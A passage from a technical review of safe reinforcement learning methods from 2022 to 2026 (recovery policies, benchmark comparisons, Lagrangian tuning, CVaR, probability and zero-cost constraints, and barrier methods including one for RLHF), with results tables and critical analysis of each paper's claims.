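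Longer recoveries also cause problems. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes robots that move back and forth at the edge of a danger zone because the task policy drives them in and the recovery policy drives them out. The safety buffer seems prone to the same problem. The lookup stops as soon as the risk falls below 0.5, so the policy may then drive straight back. Each repetition adds another "successful" recovery to the buffer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) proposes intervening only to keep the agent out of states from which failure is unavoidable, which leaves the task policy more freedom.

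### SafeExplorer

The closest on-policy successor is *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, July 2026), a method for walking robots. It trains PPO alongside a recovery policy that takes control when the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose and keeps control until the robot returns. The region grows during training.

PPO updates the task policy only on steps that the task policy controlled, although recoveries still affect the returns of earlier steps. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this removes the bias from overrides if the state alone determines when the recovery policy acts. The safety buffer doesn't meet this condition, because its lookup also depends on the proposed action.

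SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to copy recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. The safety buffer similarly stores only successes, but in SafeExplorer the task policy itself learns from them.

The table shows the number of falls during training, averaged over ten seeds. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Go1 is a simulation of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
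|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| On-policy version of Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

PPO had 21 to 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer. SafeExplorer's safety advantage over the constrained methods was less consistent. They were about as safe on HalfCheetah, and CPO was as safe on Ant, but SafeExplorer earned more reward on all three robots, including 2.3 times as much as CPO on Ant.

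An override can also make an agent less safe, as it did on Ant. The recovery policy there succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, and the on-policy version of Recovery RL fell more often than PPO with no protection. SafeExplorer, which copies only successful recoveries, reached the target reward on all ten seeds, while the versions without this filter reached it on two at most.

On HalfCheetah, the version that only corrected the bias earned the lowest reward of all the variants, because the policy no longer learned from the steps under recovery control. The full method had 3 to 11 times fewer falls than the version with a biased update, but it included two changes besides the correction.

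The table excludes falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues include them, the advantage over PPO shrinks from a factor of 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. A designer who reuses the same recovery policy for many training runs incurs these extra falls only once.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the finished policies with recovery switched off, which would have resolved the uncertainty about the safety buffer. On Ant, SafeExplorer's policy averaged 90 falls, compared with 939 for PPO's, and earned about ten times the reward. On Go1, SafeExplorer's policy earned less than it did with recovery on, so it still partly depended on recovery.

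## 2022 to 2026: larger and stricter comparisons

Most of the results so far come from researchers who introduced a new method and ran the competing methods themselves. A competing method may do badly in these comparisons because the idea behind it is weak or because the researchers implemented it poorly. From 2023, several groups tried to separate these explanations by running many methods on the same tasks with the same code.

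### Shared tasks and shared code

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the 2019 benchmark because the software linking it to its physics simulator was no longer supported. They kept the three robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and added a racing car, a four-legged ant and new tasks, such as running under a speed limit. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and checked it against older libraries at a cost limit of 25. Each cell in the table below gives the return as a share of plain PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

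| Method and task | SafePO | OpenAI's 2019 code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Goal with Point | 0.78; 1.10 | 0.81; 1.99 | 0.28; 2.05 |
| CPO, speed-limited humanoid | 0.71; 0.01 | 0.05; 0.19 | 0.36; 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Goal with Point | 0.72; 0.91 | 0.65; 0.94 | 0.33; 0.72 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, speed-limited humanoid | 0.72; 2.38 | 0.05; 0.01 | 0.71; 0.79 |

On the Goal task, CPO exceeds the limit by 10% in one library and by about 100% in the other two. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between algorithms, so a comparison that takes its baselines from different libraries is weak evidence.

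Within a single library, the methods perform similarly on the six speed-limited tasks. PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and its return by 45%, and CPO did about as well. The methods differ much more on the 20 navigation tasks, which have random layouts. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of them and kept 36% of PPO's return on average, while CPO met it on 8 and kept 67%, the same trade-off between safety and return as in 2019. These averages need some care because CPO earned more than twice PPO's return in one Push task, which suggests that PPO had not learned it. In the five Button tasks, no constrained method kept more than 27% of PPO's return.

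Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), many of them from the same team, built a larger framework called *OmniSafe*. It covers dozens of methods, both on-policy and off-policy, whereas OpenAI's 2019 code had only four algorithms and depended on an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. An adapter converts each problem into the form a method expects, so a researcher can swap methods without rewriting everything else.

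OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results on 14 tasks after 10 million steps, again with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost met the limit, along with the figures for the easier Goal task with Point.

| Method | Speed-limited tasks met (of 6) | Navigation tasks met (of 8) | Point Goal: return | Point Goal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
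| CPO | 6 | 0 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 31.1 |
| PPO with PID | 6 | 2 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| TRPO with PID | 6 | 4 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

The newer methods do not clearly beat the older ones. TRPO with PID did best in navigation but still exceeded the cost limit on half the tasks. In the full results, only methods that end an episode once its cost allowance runs out met the limit on all 14 tasks, and ending the episode then prevents them from exceeding the limit by much.

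CPO looks much better here than it did in 2019. Its cost averaged 40 over the eight navigation tasks, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 184 for plain PPO. It always exceeded the cost limit, but by about 90% less than PPO did. The 2019 comparison used different code and included Doggo, the robot on which CPO did worst, and both may have contributed to the earlier result.

### Oscillation during training

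OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the cost of training episodes on four tasks, with five seeds per method, because final averages don't show how cost changes during training. PPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards, but its cost swung widely around the limit. PID control reduced the largest violations, and CUP, which corrects each update by moving the policy back towards the limit, kept more of its episodes below the limit. CPO's cost also fluctuated, though less than PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O and PCPO had fewer violations but earned lower rewards.

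Although the study is about extremes, its plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may include the worst accidents. P3O looks cautious in this study, but it exceeded the limit on all eight tasks in the navigation results above.

Ji and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above the limit and far below it.

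### GUARD and a target of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared plain TRPO with seven safe methods on 72 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. Every method builds on TRPO and uses the same network and training procedure, so only the safety component differs. The robots include drones and arms, and some obstacles, called ghosts, chase the robot.

Each safe method aimed for a cost of zero. Zhao and colleagues report that CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. In a closer analysis of four test suites, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but had much lower returns on complex robots. CPO and PCPO were less safe, with returns close to TRPO's.

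Two of the seven methods replace dangerous actions. One is the safety layer from 2018, and the other adjusts an action step by step until its estimated cost falls. Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about how safe these overrides are. In their overall summary, they report that the overrides had lower costs than the other methods, but in their closer analysis they rank them as the least safe group. The results seem to depend heavily on the type of robot. On robot arms, the overrides did well on both reward and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. On the ant, the overrides failed to learn safe behaviour. They also provided no protection during the first third of training, which was used to collect data for their danger estimates.

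Zhao and colleagues measure each method's cost relative to TRPO's. Most safe methods had lower relative costs with ghosts, which chase the agent, than with fixed hazards, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that safe methods cope well with harder obstacles. But TRPO's own cost rose sharply with ghosts, so a safe method's relative cost could fall even if it had more accidents. For example, if TRPO's cost doubles from 50 to 100 and a safe method's rises from 20 to 30, the safe method's relative cost falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

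### 25 fixed penalties and two automatic rules

The comparisons above each use a single cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (published October 2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues investigated how much results depend on the choice of limit.

They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, the Point robot does Circle, Goal, Button or Push, and in the others Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah or Ant runs under a speed limit. On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier for a given limit: the best fixed value from the first experiment, the ordinary adaptive rule, and PID control, which also responds to the current excess. The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for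 running. With ten seeds for everything, this comes to

8 tasks × (25 fixed multipliers + 3 rules × 2 limits) × 10 seeds = 2,480 runs

Each run lasted 35 million steps. The reported returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training, so they measure policies that have almost finished learning and exclude earlier accidents.

### What a tighter limit costs

Each fixed multiplier produces a policy with a certain cost and return. Plotting return against cost for all 25 policies gives a curve of the best return found at each cost, known as a *Pareto frontier*. Its slope is the extra return an agent gains for each extra unit of cost allowed, so tightening the cost limit reduces return more where the curve is steeper.

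The results for the Goal task give a rough idea of the size of the slope. With the ordinary adaptive rule, the agent earned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06 and 22.83 at a cost of 25.52:

(22.83 − 6.62) / (25.52 − 9.06) ≈ 1

Each unit of cost was worth about one point of return, and tightening the limit from 25 to 10 removed 71% of the return.

The slope also explains why fixed multipliers are hard to choose. An agent that maximises return minus λ times cost accepts more cost until the next unit adds only λ to its return, which is where the slope equals λ. On a straight stretch the slope is the same everywhere, so a tiny change in λ can move the agent from one end to the other, as in the earlier example with two actions. (Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients, so their multipliers are not exactly slopes.) In the Button task, where the curve is nearly straight, the multiplier they picked for a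 limit of 25 produced a cost of 14.11, and the one for a limit of 10 produced 11.39. They attribute such misses mainly to smoothing of the curve across noisy seeds.

The difficulty can also change within a task. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. An agent could do better in the middle by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between a policy from the low end and one from the high end. Its average results could reach the straight line between the two, which lies above the dip in the curve. The curve therefore shows what PPO achieved with fixed penalties, not the best possible results.

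### No rule won throughout

Eight tasks with two cost limits each make 16 contests. The winner of each contest is the rule with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Rule | Contests won | Times above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary adaptive rule | 7 | 4 |
| PID | 6 | 7 |

Goal with Point at a limit of 25 had no winner, because all three rules exceeded the limit. The fixed multiplier ended with a cost of 25.48, the ordinary rule with 25.52 and PID with 30.84. The fixed multiplier's excess of 0.48 is smaller than the uncertainty in an average over ten seeds. The ordinary rule's excess is probably real but is only 2% of the limit. PID's excess is more than ten times as large.

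The winning method often changed with the limit. In the Button and Push tasks, the ordinary rule won at a limit of 10 and PID won at 25. Results varied widely between seeds, so some of these wins may be due to chance. With the ordinary rule, the Ant agent scored 3,387 at a limit of 25 but only 2,727 at 400. Any policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so the lower score must have been due to training rather than the limit.

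Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each method at several limits, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for Goal, and 5 and 400 for Ant. They also ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, because a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that exceed it.

Their results are weak evidence against PID, because they tried only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in 2020. By the formulas in the paper, a cost 10 above the limit raises the ordinary multiplier by 0.35 in one update but adds only 0.002 under PID, so the controller meant to react faster was much slower. This may be why PID ended at a cost of 27.47 on Goal when the limit was 10.

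PID's return on Goal with Point was 24.73 in this study, 8.4 in OmniSafe's results and 6.4 in the CSPO comparison, so the controllers called PID behave very differently.

### Reusing old data

Off-policy methods may need fewer risky steps because they train on old data repeatedly. In OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of 21.5 and a cost of 19 after 3 million steps on Goal with Point, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 13.0 and a cost of 25.8 after 10 million. On the speed-limited ant, however, SAC had a return of only 1,897 after 1 million steps, compared with 3,262 for PPO-Lagrangian after 10 million.

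Off-policy learning has two safety problems of its own. The agent tends to underestimate costs, and it often explores by shifting its actions towards higher optimistic estimates of reward. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) introduces COX-Q, a method that limits these shifts. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the agent may shift towards higher reward until the predicted cost reaches the limit. For example, if the predicted cost is 2 below the limit and rises by 4 per unit of shift, the agent can shift by at most 0.5. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, the agent looks for a direction that neither lowers its estimated reward nor raises its estimated cost. To counter underestimation, several networks predict the whole range of possible costs, and in the running tasks the algorithm discards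 the lowest predictions.

With ten seeds per task, COX-Q learned the running tasks in far fewer steps than the on-policy methods and kept its training cost near or below the limit. (The paper gives this limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another.) In navigation, the on-policy methods also stayed within the limit but earned much less reward. COX-Q exceeded it early in training, when its cost estimates were still too low, and changing the exploration rule made little difference.

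Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars for 512,000 steps and tested each finished policy on 2,000 drives per scenario. CAL is an earlier off-policy method designed to raise its cost estimates. Each cell gives the figures for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction.

| Method | Collisions in tests | Collisions and off-road events in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 331, 183, 195 | 3,697, 4,969, 5,513 |
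| SAC with a multiplier | 194, 33, 55 | 1,570, 1,755, 1,965 |
| CAL | 186, 23, 36 | 1,544, 739, 1,675 |
| COX-Q | 99, 12, 21 | 1,665, 1,123, 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions of these four, but CAL had fewer accidents during training in every scenario. Even SAC with an ordinary multiplier had less than half as many training accidents as PPO. Most of PPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from learning on-policy with so few steps, and COX-Q's new way of exploring seems to explain little of it. The evidence is thin because Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario.

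### Is an equal number of steps fair?

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) compared an off-policy method directly with CPO and CUP. When the agent's cost estimate for an action is above the limit, the algorithm samples small changes to that action, looks for one that lowers the estimate, and trains the policy towards it. This happens only during updates, so the method never overrides the agent's actions in the environment. A second multiplier strengthens the correction each time the algorithm finds a better action. It does not weaken once the policy is safe, so the correction returns at full strength if the policy goes over the limit again.

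Liu and colleagues ran all methods for the same number of steps, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows their results for CPO and the SAC version of SGPC, along with OmniSafe's results for CPO after 10 million steps. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Task and equal budget | CPO, equal budget | CPO, 10 million steps | SGPC, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 1 million | 2,369; 35.2 | 3,099; 14.1 | 2,886; 7.0 |
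| HalfCheetah, 1 million | 1,802; 30.4 | 2,786; 4.7 | 2,658; 0.0 |
| Walker, 1 million | 1,520; 44.9 | 2,075; 21.9 | 2,831; 1.5 |
| Humanoid, 3 million | 5,393; 1.7 | 6,465; 0.2 | 6,006; 0.0 |
| Goal with Point, 3 million | 7.1; 19.4 | 20.5; 28.8 | 25.6; 12.6 |
| Goal with Car, 3 million | 12.1; 29.6 | 25.5; 43.3 | 31.8; 13.0 |

With the same number of training steps, SGPC beat CPO on both measures in all six of these tasks, though CUP earned a higher return than SGPC on Hopper while staying within the cost limit. With more steps, CPO met the limit on all four running robots and exceeded SGPC's return on three. In the two Goal tasks, the extra steps raised CPO's return but left its cost above the limit, so too little training does not explain SGPC's lead there. The 10-million-step figures come from a separate set of experiments, so small differences mean little.

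Liu and colleagues note that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. Giving each method the same number of steps is fair when each step is expensive or dangerous, as on a real robot, because needing more steps is then a defect. But it is an unfair test of which method eventually produces the better policy, particularly in a simulator, where on-policy methods can easily gather millions of steps.

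Even on real hardware, the number of steps is only a proxy for harm. An off-policy agent that needs a tenth as many steps as an on-policy one could do five times as much harm per step and still do half as much in total. A fairer comparison would measure the total cost each method incurs before it first reaches a given return within the cost limit. The SGPC results for CPO and CUP give the cost of the finished policies but not this total.

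### How to read a safety comparison

Five details are worth checking before accepting that one method is safer than another:

- **Limit:** A ranking at one cost limit may not hold at another. The best comparisons include a limit that forces agents to give up a substantial part of their return.
- **Seeds:** The number of separate training runs matters more than the number of test episodes, even when there are 2,000 of those.
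- **Training cost:** The total should include pretraining and any runs used to choose settings. A cost rate (cost per step) also needs the number of steps beside it.
- **Final cost:** A high return means little if the agent broke the limit to earn it. The size of the excess matters too, since 25.5 and 50 both count as failures at a limit of 25.
- **Spread across runs:** With PID and a limit of 25, HalfCheetah's cost in the study by Spoor and colleagues was 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28. Nine runs at 8 and one at 97 would give almost the same figures, and the designer might deploy the tenth.

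## 2022 to 2026: from an average limit to no violations

Suppose a robot stays out of hazards for 39 episodes and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one. Its average cost is 25, so it meets the cost limit used in most of the comparisons so far. A designer who worries about the fortieth episode needs a stricter requirement, and researchers have tried four:

- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** a limit on the average cost of the worst share of episodes.
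- **Probability of violation:** a limit on the share of episodes whose total cost is too high.
- **State-wise limit:** a limit on the cost of every single step, not on the total.
- **Zero cost:** no unsafe step in any episode.

The table applies each requirement to the 40 episodes.

| Requirement | Value for the 40 episodes | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 25 | 500 | No |
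| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 2.5% | Yes |
| No step above 0.5 in 99% of episodes | 97.5% | No |
| No cost at all | One unsafe episode | No |

With the same share of episodes and cost limit, a probability limit is looser than CVaR because it counts an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 1,000.

### TRC: the worst share of episodes

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, add a CVaR limit to CPO's trust region. Estimating CVaR directly wastes data, since only the worst episodes count. They therefore assume that the discounted total cost follows a normal distribution, which makes CVaR a simple function of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For the worst eighth of episodes, the share they used, it is

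CVaR ≈ μ + 1.65σ

An extra network estimates the expected square of future cost, and the algorithm uses this estimate to calculate σ. The rest of the update, including the recovery step, is the same as in CPO.

The tests used Safety Gym's Goal task with five seeds and a limit of 0.025 violations per step. With the Point robot, CPO's average of 0.020 was within the limit, but its CVaR was 0.058. TRC averaged 0.003 with a CVaR of 0.017. TRC also had the highest score with all three robots. The score is the return divided by (1 + the number of violations).

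Kim and Oh report that TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the next best method. That figure is the average of four ratios, and most of the gain comes from the 3.91 for a wheeled robot called Jackal. The other ratios were 1.55, 1.21 and 1.06. After training in simulation, TRC's policy completed ten trips on a real Jackal without hitting an obstacle, while CPO's policy hit one on four of its ten. Ten trips without a collision are encouraging, but a policy that hits an obstacle on a quarter of its trips would still achieve this about 6% of the time.

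The formula's weak point is its assumption that costs follow a normal distribution. For the worst eighth of the 40 episodes above, it gives a CVaR of 282, which errs on the cautious side because the true value is 200. For the worst 2.5%, it gives 390 when the true value is 1,000. Kim and Oh also used the formula to check whether their finished policies met the limit, so their test could not reveal this kind of error.

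### Canary: the probability of a bad episode

The direct way to limit the probability of a bad episode is to label each episode 1 if its total cost is too high and 0 otherwise, then limit the average label. This gives the algorithm very few bad episodes to learn from. If 2% of episodes are bad, a batch of 50 contains none 36% of the time.

Tangri and Calliess call their method Canary. It avoids the problem with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

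probability that cost ≥ μ + x is at most σ² / (σ² + x²)

Keeping the right-hand side below a permitted probability ε leads to the condition

μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ cost limit

At ε = 0.02, the square root is exactly 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost can be at most 30. A normal distribution would allow about 79, but this bound is stricter because it has to hold for every possible distribution.

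Estimates of the mean and variance use every episode in the batch, not just the bad ones, so they stay usable when ε is small. The variance depends on the square of the total cost, and how much a step adds to that square depends on the cost so far. A step that costs 1 adds only 1 at the start of an episode, but it adds 7 if the agent has already accumulated a cost of 3, because the square rises from 9 to 16. Canary therefore includes the cost so far in the state, so it can predict the variance of a new policy in the same way that CPO predicts the mean.

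The experiments used 30 seeds per task and a permitted probability of 2%. EcoAnt limits the energy an ant robot uses, PointGoal is a version of the Goal task, and IcyLake is a small grid with costly tiles. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method that learns the distribution of costs. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Canary: bad episodes | Canary: runs within 2% | Canary: return | CVaR-CPO: runs within 2% | CVaR-CPO: return |
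|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% | 100% | 81 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable as every other method on all three tasks, but it got much less reward than unconstrained PPO, which had returns of 1,321, 69 and 1.0. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was as reliable as Canary and may have had a higher return, although its return varied widely between seeds.

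Canary's policies did not satisfy its own condition in any EcoAnt or PointGoal run. The condition requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost, but it was typically 6.1 above on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Bad episodes were still rare because real cost distributions have lighter tails than the worst case that Cantelli's inequality allows. But their tails are much heavier than those of a normal distribution. Tangri and Calliess calculate that assuming a normal distribution would understate the frequency of bad episodes by a factor of 2 million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal. This is strong evidence against using TRC's formula for very small probabilities.

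Canary has a statistical advantage only when the share of episodes with any cost exceeds the permitted probability ε, and the advantage grows with that share. If the cost is energy use, every episode has some. If the only cost is a collision that happens in fewer than 2% of episodes, the advantage at ε = 0.02 disappears, because the variance also depends on a handful of episodes.

### ASCPO: the worst step

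A low total cost can also hide a single very dangerous step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASCPO, which limits the highest cost of any step in an episode. To express this maximum as a sum, ASCPO tracks the highest cost so far and counts only the amount by which a new step exceeds it. If four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.7.

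An earlier method, SCPO, limited the average of this maximum. ASCPO also takes its spread into account:

mean + k × variance ≤ w

Here w is the highest permitted cost of a step, and k sets the level of caution. The variance arises because episodes that begin in the same state can turn out differently, and because some starting states are more dangerous than others. ASCPO estimates an upper bound for each part of the variance from the old policy's data.

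Zhao and colleagues prove that the maximum stays within w with a probability of at least

1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance a policy can have. With k = 10, the guaranteed probability is 99% if ψ is 1 but only 50% if ψ is 0.01. A robot that stands still outside every hazard has no variance at all, and at ψ = 0 the guaranteed probability is 0. The proof excludes that case by assuming that ψ is positive, but the designer still has to know its value to choose k.

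In the reported experiments on simulated robot tasks, ASCPO handled state-wise limits significantly better than existing methods. The method suits costs that rise gradually, such as closeness to a pedestrian. If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the episode's maximum cost shows only whether a violation occurred, so ASCPO's limit becomes another limit on the probability of a violation.

### SB-TRPO: zero cost

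Zero cost calls for new algorithms because Lagrangian methods and CPO both have trouble with a cost limit of 0. The cost can never fall below that limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. Almost any policy that still explores has some cost, so CPO keeps taking recovery steps, which ignore reward.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small example how this can trap an agent. The only route to the reward leads through a second state, where one action is unsafe and another is safe. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. An inexperienced agent sometimes takes the unsafe one, and the quickest way to reduce its safety cost is to stop entering the state, so CPO does that and never learns the safe route.

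SB-TRPO first calculates the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction β of that reduction and can use the remaining freedom to improve the return. At β = 1 the method is essentially CPO. Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75.

In practice, the algorithm computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them, giving cost just enough weight to achieve the required reduction. The earlier example with two weights shows the effect when the policy is far above the limit:

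| Update | Change in cost | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | −1 | −4 |
| SB-TRPO, exact solution | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| SB-TRPO, mixture of two steps | −0.75 | −2.75 |

The mixture is easier to compute but loses much of the benefit here, because the best step for reducing cost works directly against increasing the return. Wagner and colleagues guarantee that the return will not fall, but only when the best step for reducing cost does not itself lower the return.

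The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten others on seven tasks, using five seeds, 20 million steps and a cost limit of 0 for the other methods. Each table cell gives the share of episodes with zero cost, then the average return with every unsafe episode counted as 0. The navigation tasks are the harder versions.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with Car | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 81%; 11 |
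| Goal with Point | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 79%; 0.09 |
| Goal with Car | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 75%; 0.23 |
| Hopper | 100%; 860 | 100%; 880 | 60%; 72 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these three methods to make real progress on the Goal tasks, where CPO's returns were negative. It was also less safe there than the other two, with a violation in about a third of its episodes and an average cost of 18. The method finds a better compromise between reward and safety, but its cost on hard tasks is still far from zero. Wagner and colleagues partly attribute this to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

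### Keeping every policy feasible

Wagner and colleagues consider only the finished policy and assume that accidents during training happen in a simulator. Canary's results also leave out the first half of training. A guarantee of safety during learning has to cover every policy the agent runs, including the first.

A logarithmic barrier, the kind of term that IPO adds to its objective, can help with this. Call the distance between a policy's cost and the limit its *margin*. The agent maximises

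return + η × log(margin)

where η is a small constant. The barrier pushes the policy away from the limit with a weight of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1, but 10 at a margin of 0.01.

The barrier alone isn't enough, because a large update can jump over it. If the margin is 0.1 and one step reduces it by 0.3, the policy exceeds the limit. The algorithm must therefore also shorten each step so that the margin never shrinks by more than half. A margin of 0.4 can then fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but it never reaches 0.

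This argument works only if the first policy is feasible. As with IPO, the logarithm is undefined above the limit. The weight also becomes negative there, which would push the policy further above the limit.

### Safe exploration from human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier to language model training. The reward is helpfulness, and the constraints require average harmlessness scores to stay above set thresholds. The algorithm receives only people's judgments of the model's answers, not the scores themselves.

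Their November 2026 method is *zeroth-order*, which means that it finds out how to improve the policy by trying slightly altered versions of it. This creates an additional risk, because an altered policy can be unsafe even when the current one is safe. They therefore require both to be feasible. Each update has four steps:

1. The current policy writes a set of answers, and evaluators judge whether each is harmless enough. The algorithm converts the share of positive judgments into an estimated margin, then subtracts an allowance for error.
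2. For some of these answers, the algorithm alters the policy slightly in a random direction and generates a second answer with the same random numbers. The two answers are identical until the policies choose different words, which reduces the noise in the comparison.
3. Evaluators compare the answers in each pair. If 73% prefer the second, the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice puts it about 1 point ahead. Averaging these differences over many directions gives the gradient.
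4. The algorithm takes a step along the barrier's gradient, short enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every current policy and every altered policy stays within the limits. However, the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, and with three constraints it is at most about 0.00001. Halving the permitted gap to the best policy multiplies the leading term in the number of human judgments required by about 256. Another term grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 32.

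The first test of the barrier method used an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, run with ten seeds. A competing method with adaptive multipliers broke a constraint in 67% to 69% of its updates, depending on the noise. The barrier method never broke one, but it finished further from the best return.

The second test used a language model with 3 billion parameters, but the algorithm trained only an adapter with eight parameters. Simulated evaluators replaced people. Across three seeds, the barrier method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 with no estimated violations. The competing method reached 2.94, but 44% of its policies exceeded the limit.

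These results support the mechanism more than the theorem. In the less noisy version of the artificial problem, the paper's formula gives an error allowance of more than 40 for standard Bradley–Terry evaluators, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. Subtracting the full allowance would have made every margin negative, so the experiments must have used a much smaller one. The constraints apply only to average harmlessness, so a policy that satisfies them can still write some harmful answers.

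### Zero violation in finite problems

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Li, Shu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, CSTRL, keeps expected costs within their limits throughout learning while balancing several rewards. CSTRL needs a policy that is already strictly safe and whose cost is known.

CSTRL counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It uses the counts to calculate an optimistic estimate of reward, which encourages exploration, and a pessimistic estimate U of the new policy's cost. If U is above the limit d, the algorithm makes a random choice before each episode between the new policy and the safe one. It runs the safe policy with probability

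(U − d) / (U − cost of the safe policy)

For example, if the limit is 25, the safe policy's cost is 5 and U is 45, the probability of running the new policy is (25 − 5)/(45 − 5), or one half. The expected cost is then at most the average of 5 and 45, which is 25. As the counts grow, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and the new policy runs more often.

Li and colleagues describe this as zero violation for every executed policy, which is true only if the random choice counts as part of the policy. In the half of episodes where the new policy runs, the expected cost can be as high as 45, and the cost of a single episode can be higher. "Zero violation" here means that the average limit always holds, but accidents can still happen.

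The gap to the best policy shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The safe policy's cost also needs to be well below the limit, because one factor in the bound is (episode length / margin)², where the margin is the limit minus that cost. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, this factor is 2,500 for a safe policy with a cost of 5 and 1 million for one with a cost of 24.

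If the safe policy's cost is unknown, the algorithm can first estimate it by running the policy repeatedly, and the guarantee still holds. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to find one, and Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

| Method | Main assumptions | What fails in practice |
|---|---|---|
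| TRC | Normally distributed total cost, accurate estimates, very small policy changes | Costs can have much heavier tails, and the practical update drops the error terms |
| Canary | Bounded costs, accurate estimates, an update that meets both constraints | Networks make estimation errors, and the full guarantee does not cover recovery steps |
| ASCPO | A known positive minimum variance, worst-case values over all states | Nobody can calculate a maximum over states the agent has never visited |
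| SB-TRPO | For long-run convergence, finitely many states and exact updates; for each update, exact gradients and small enough steps | Sensor readings are continuous, and gradients come from noisy samples |
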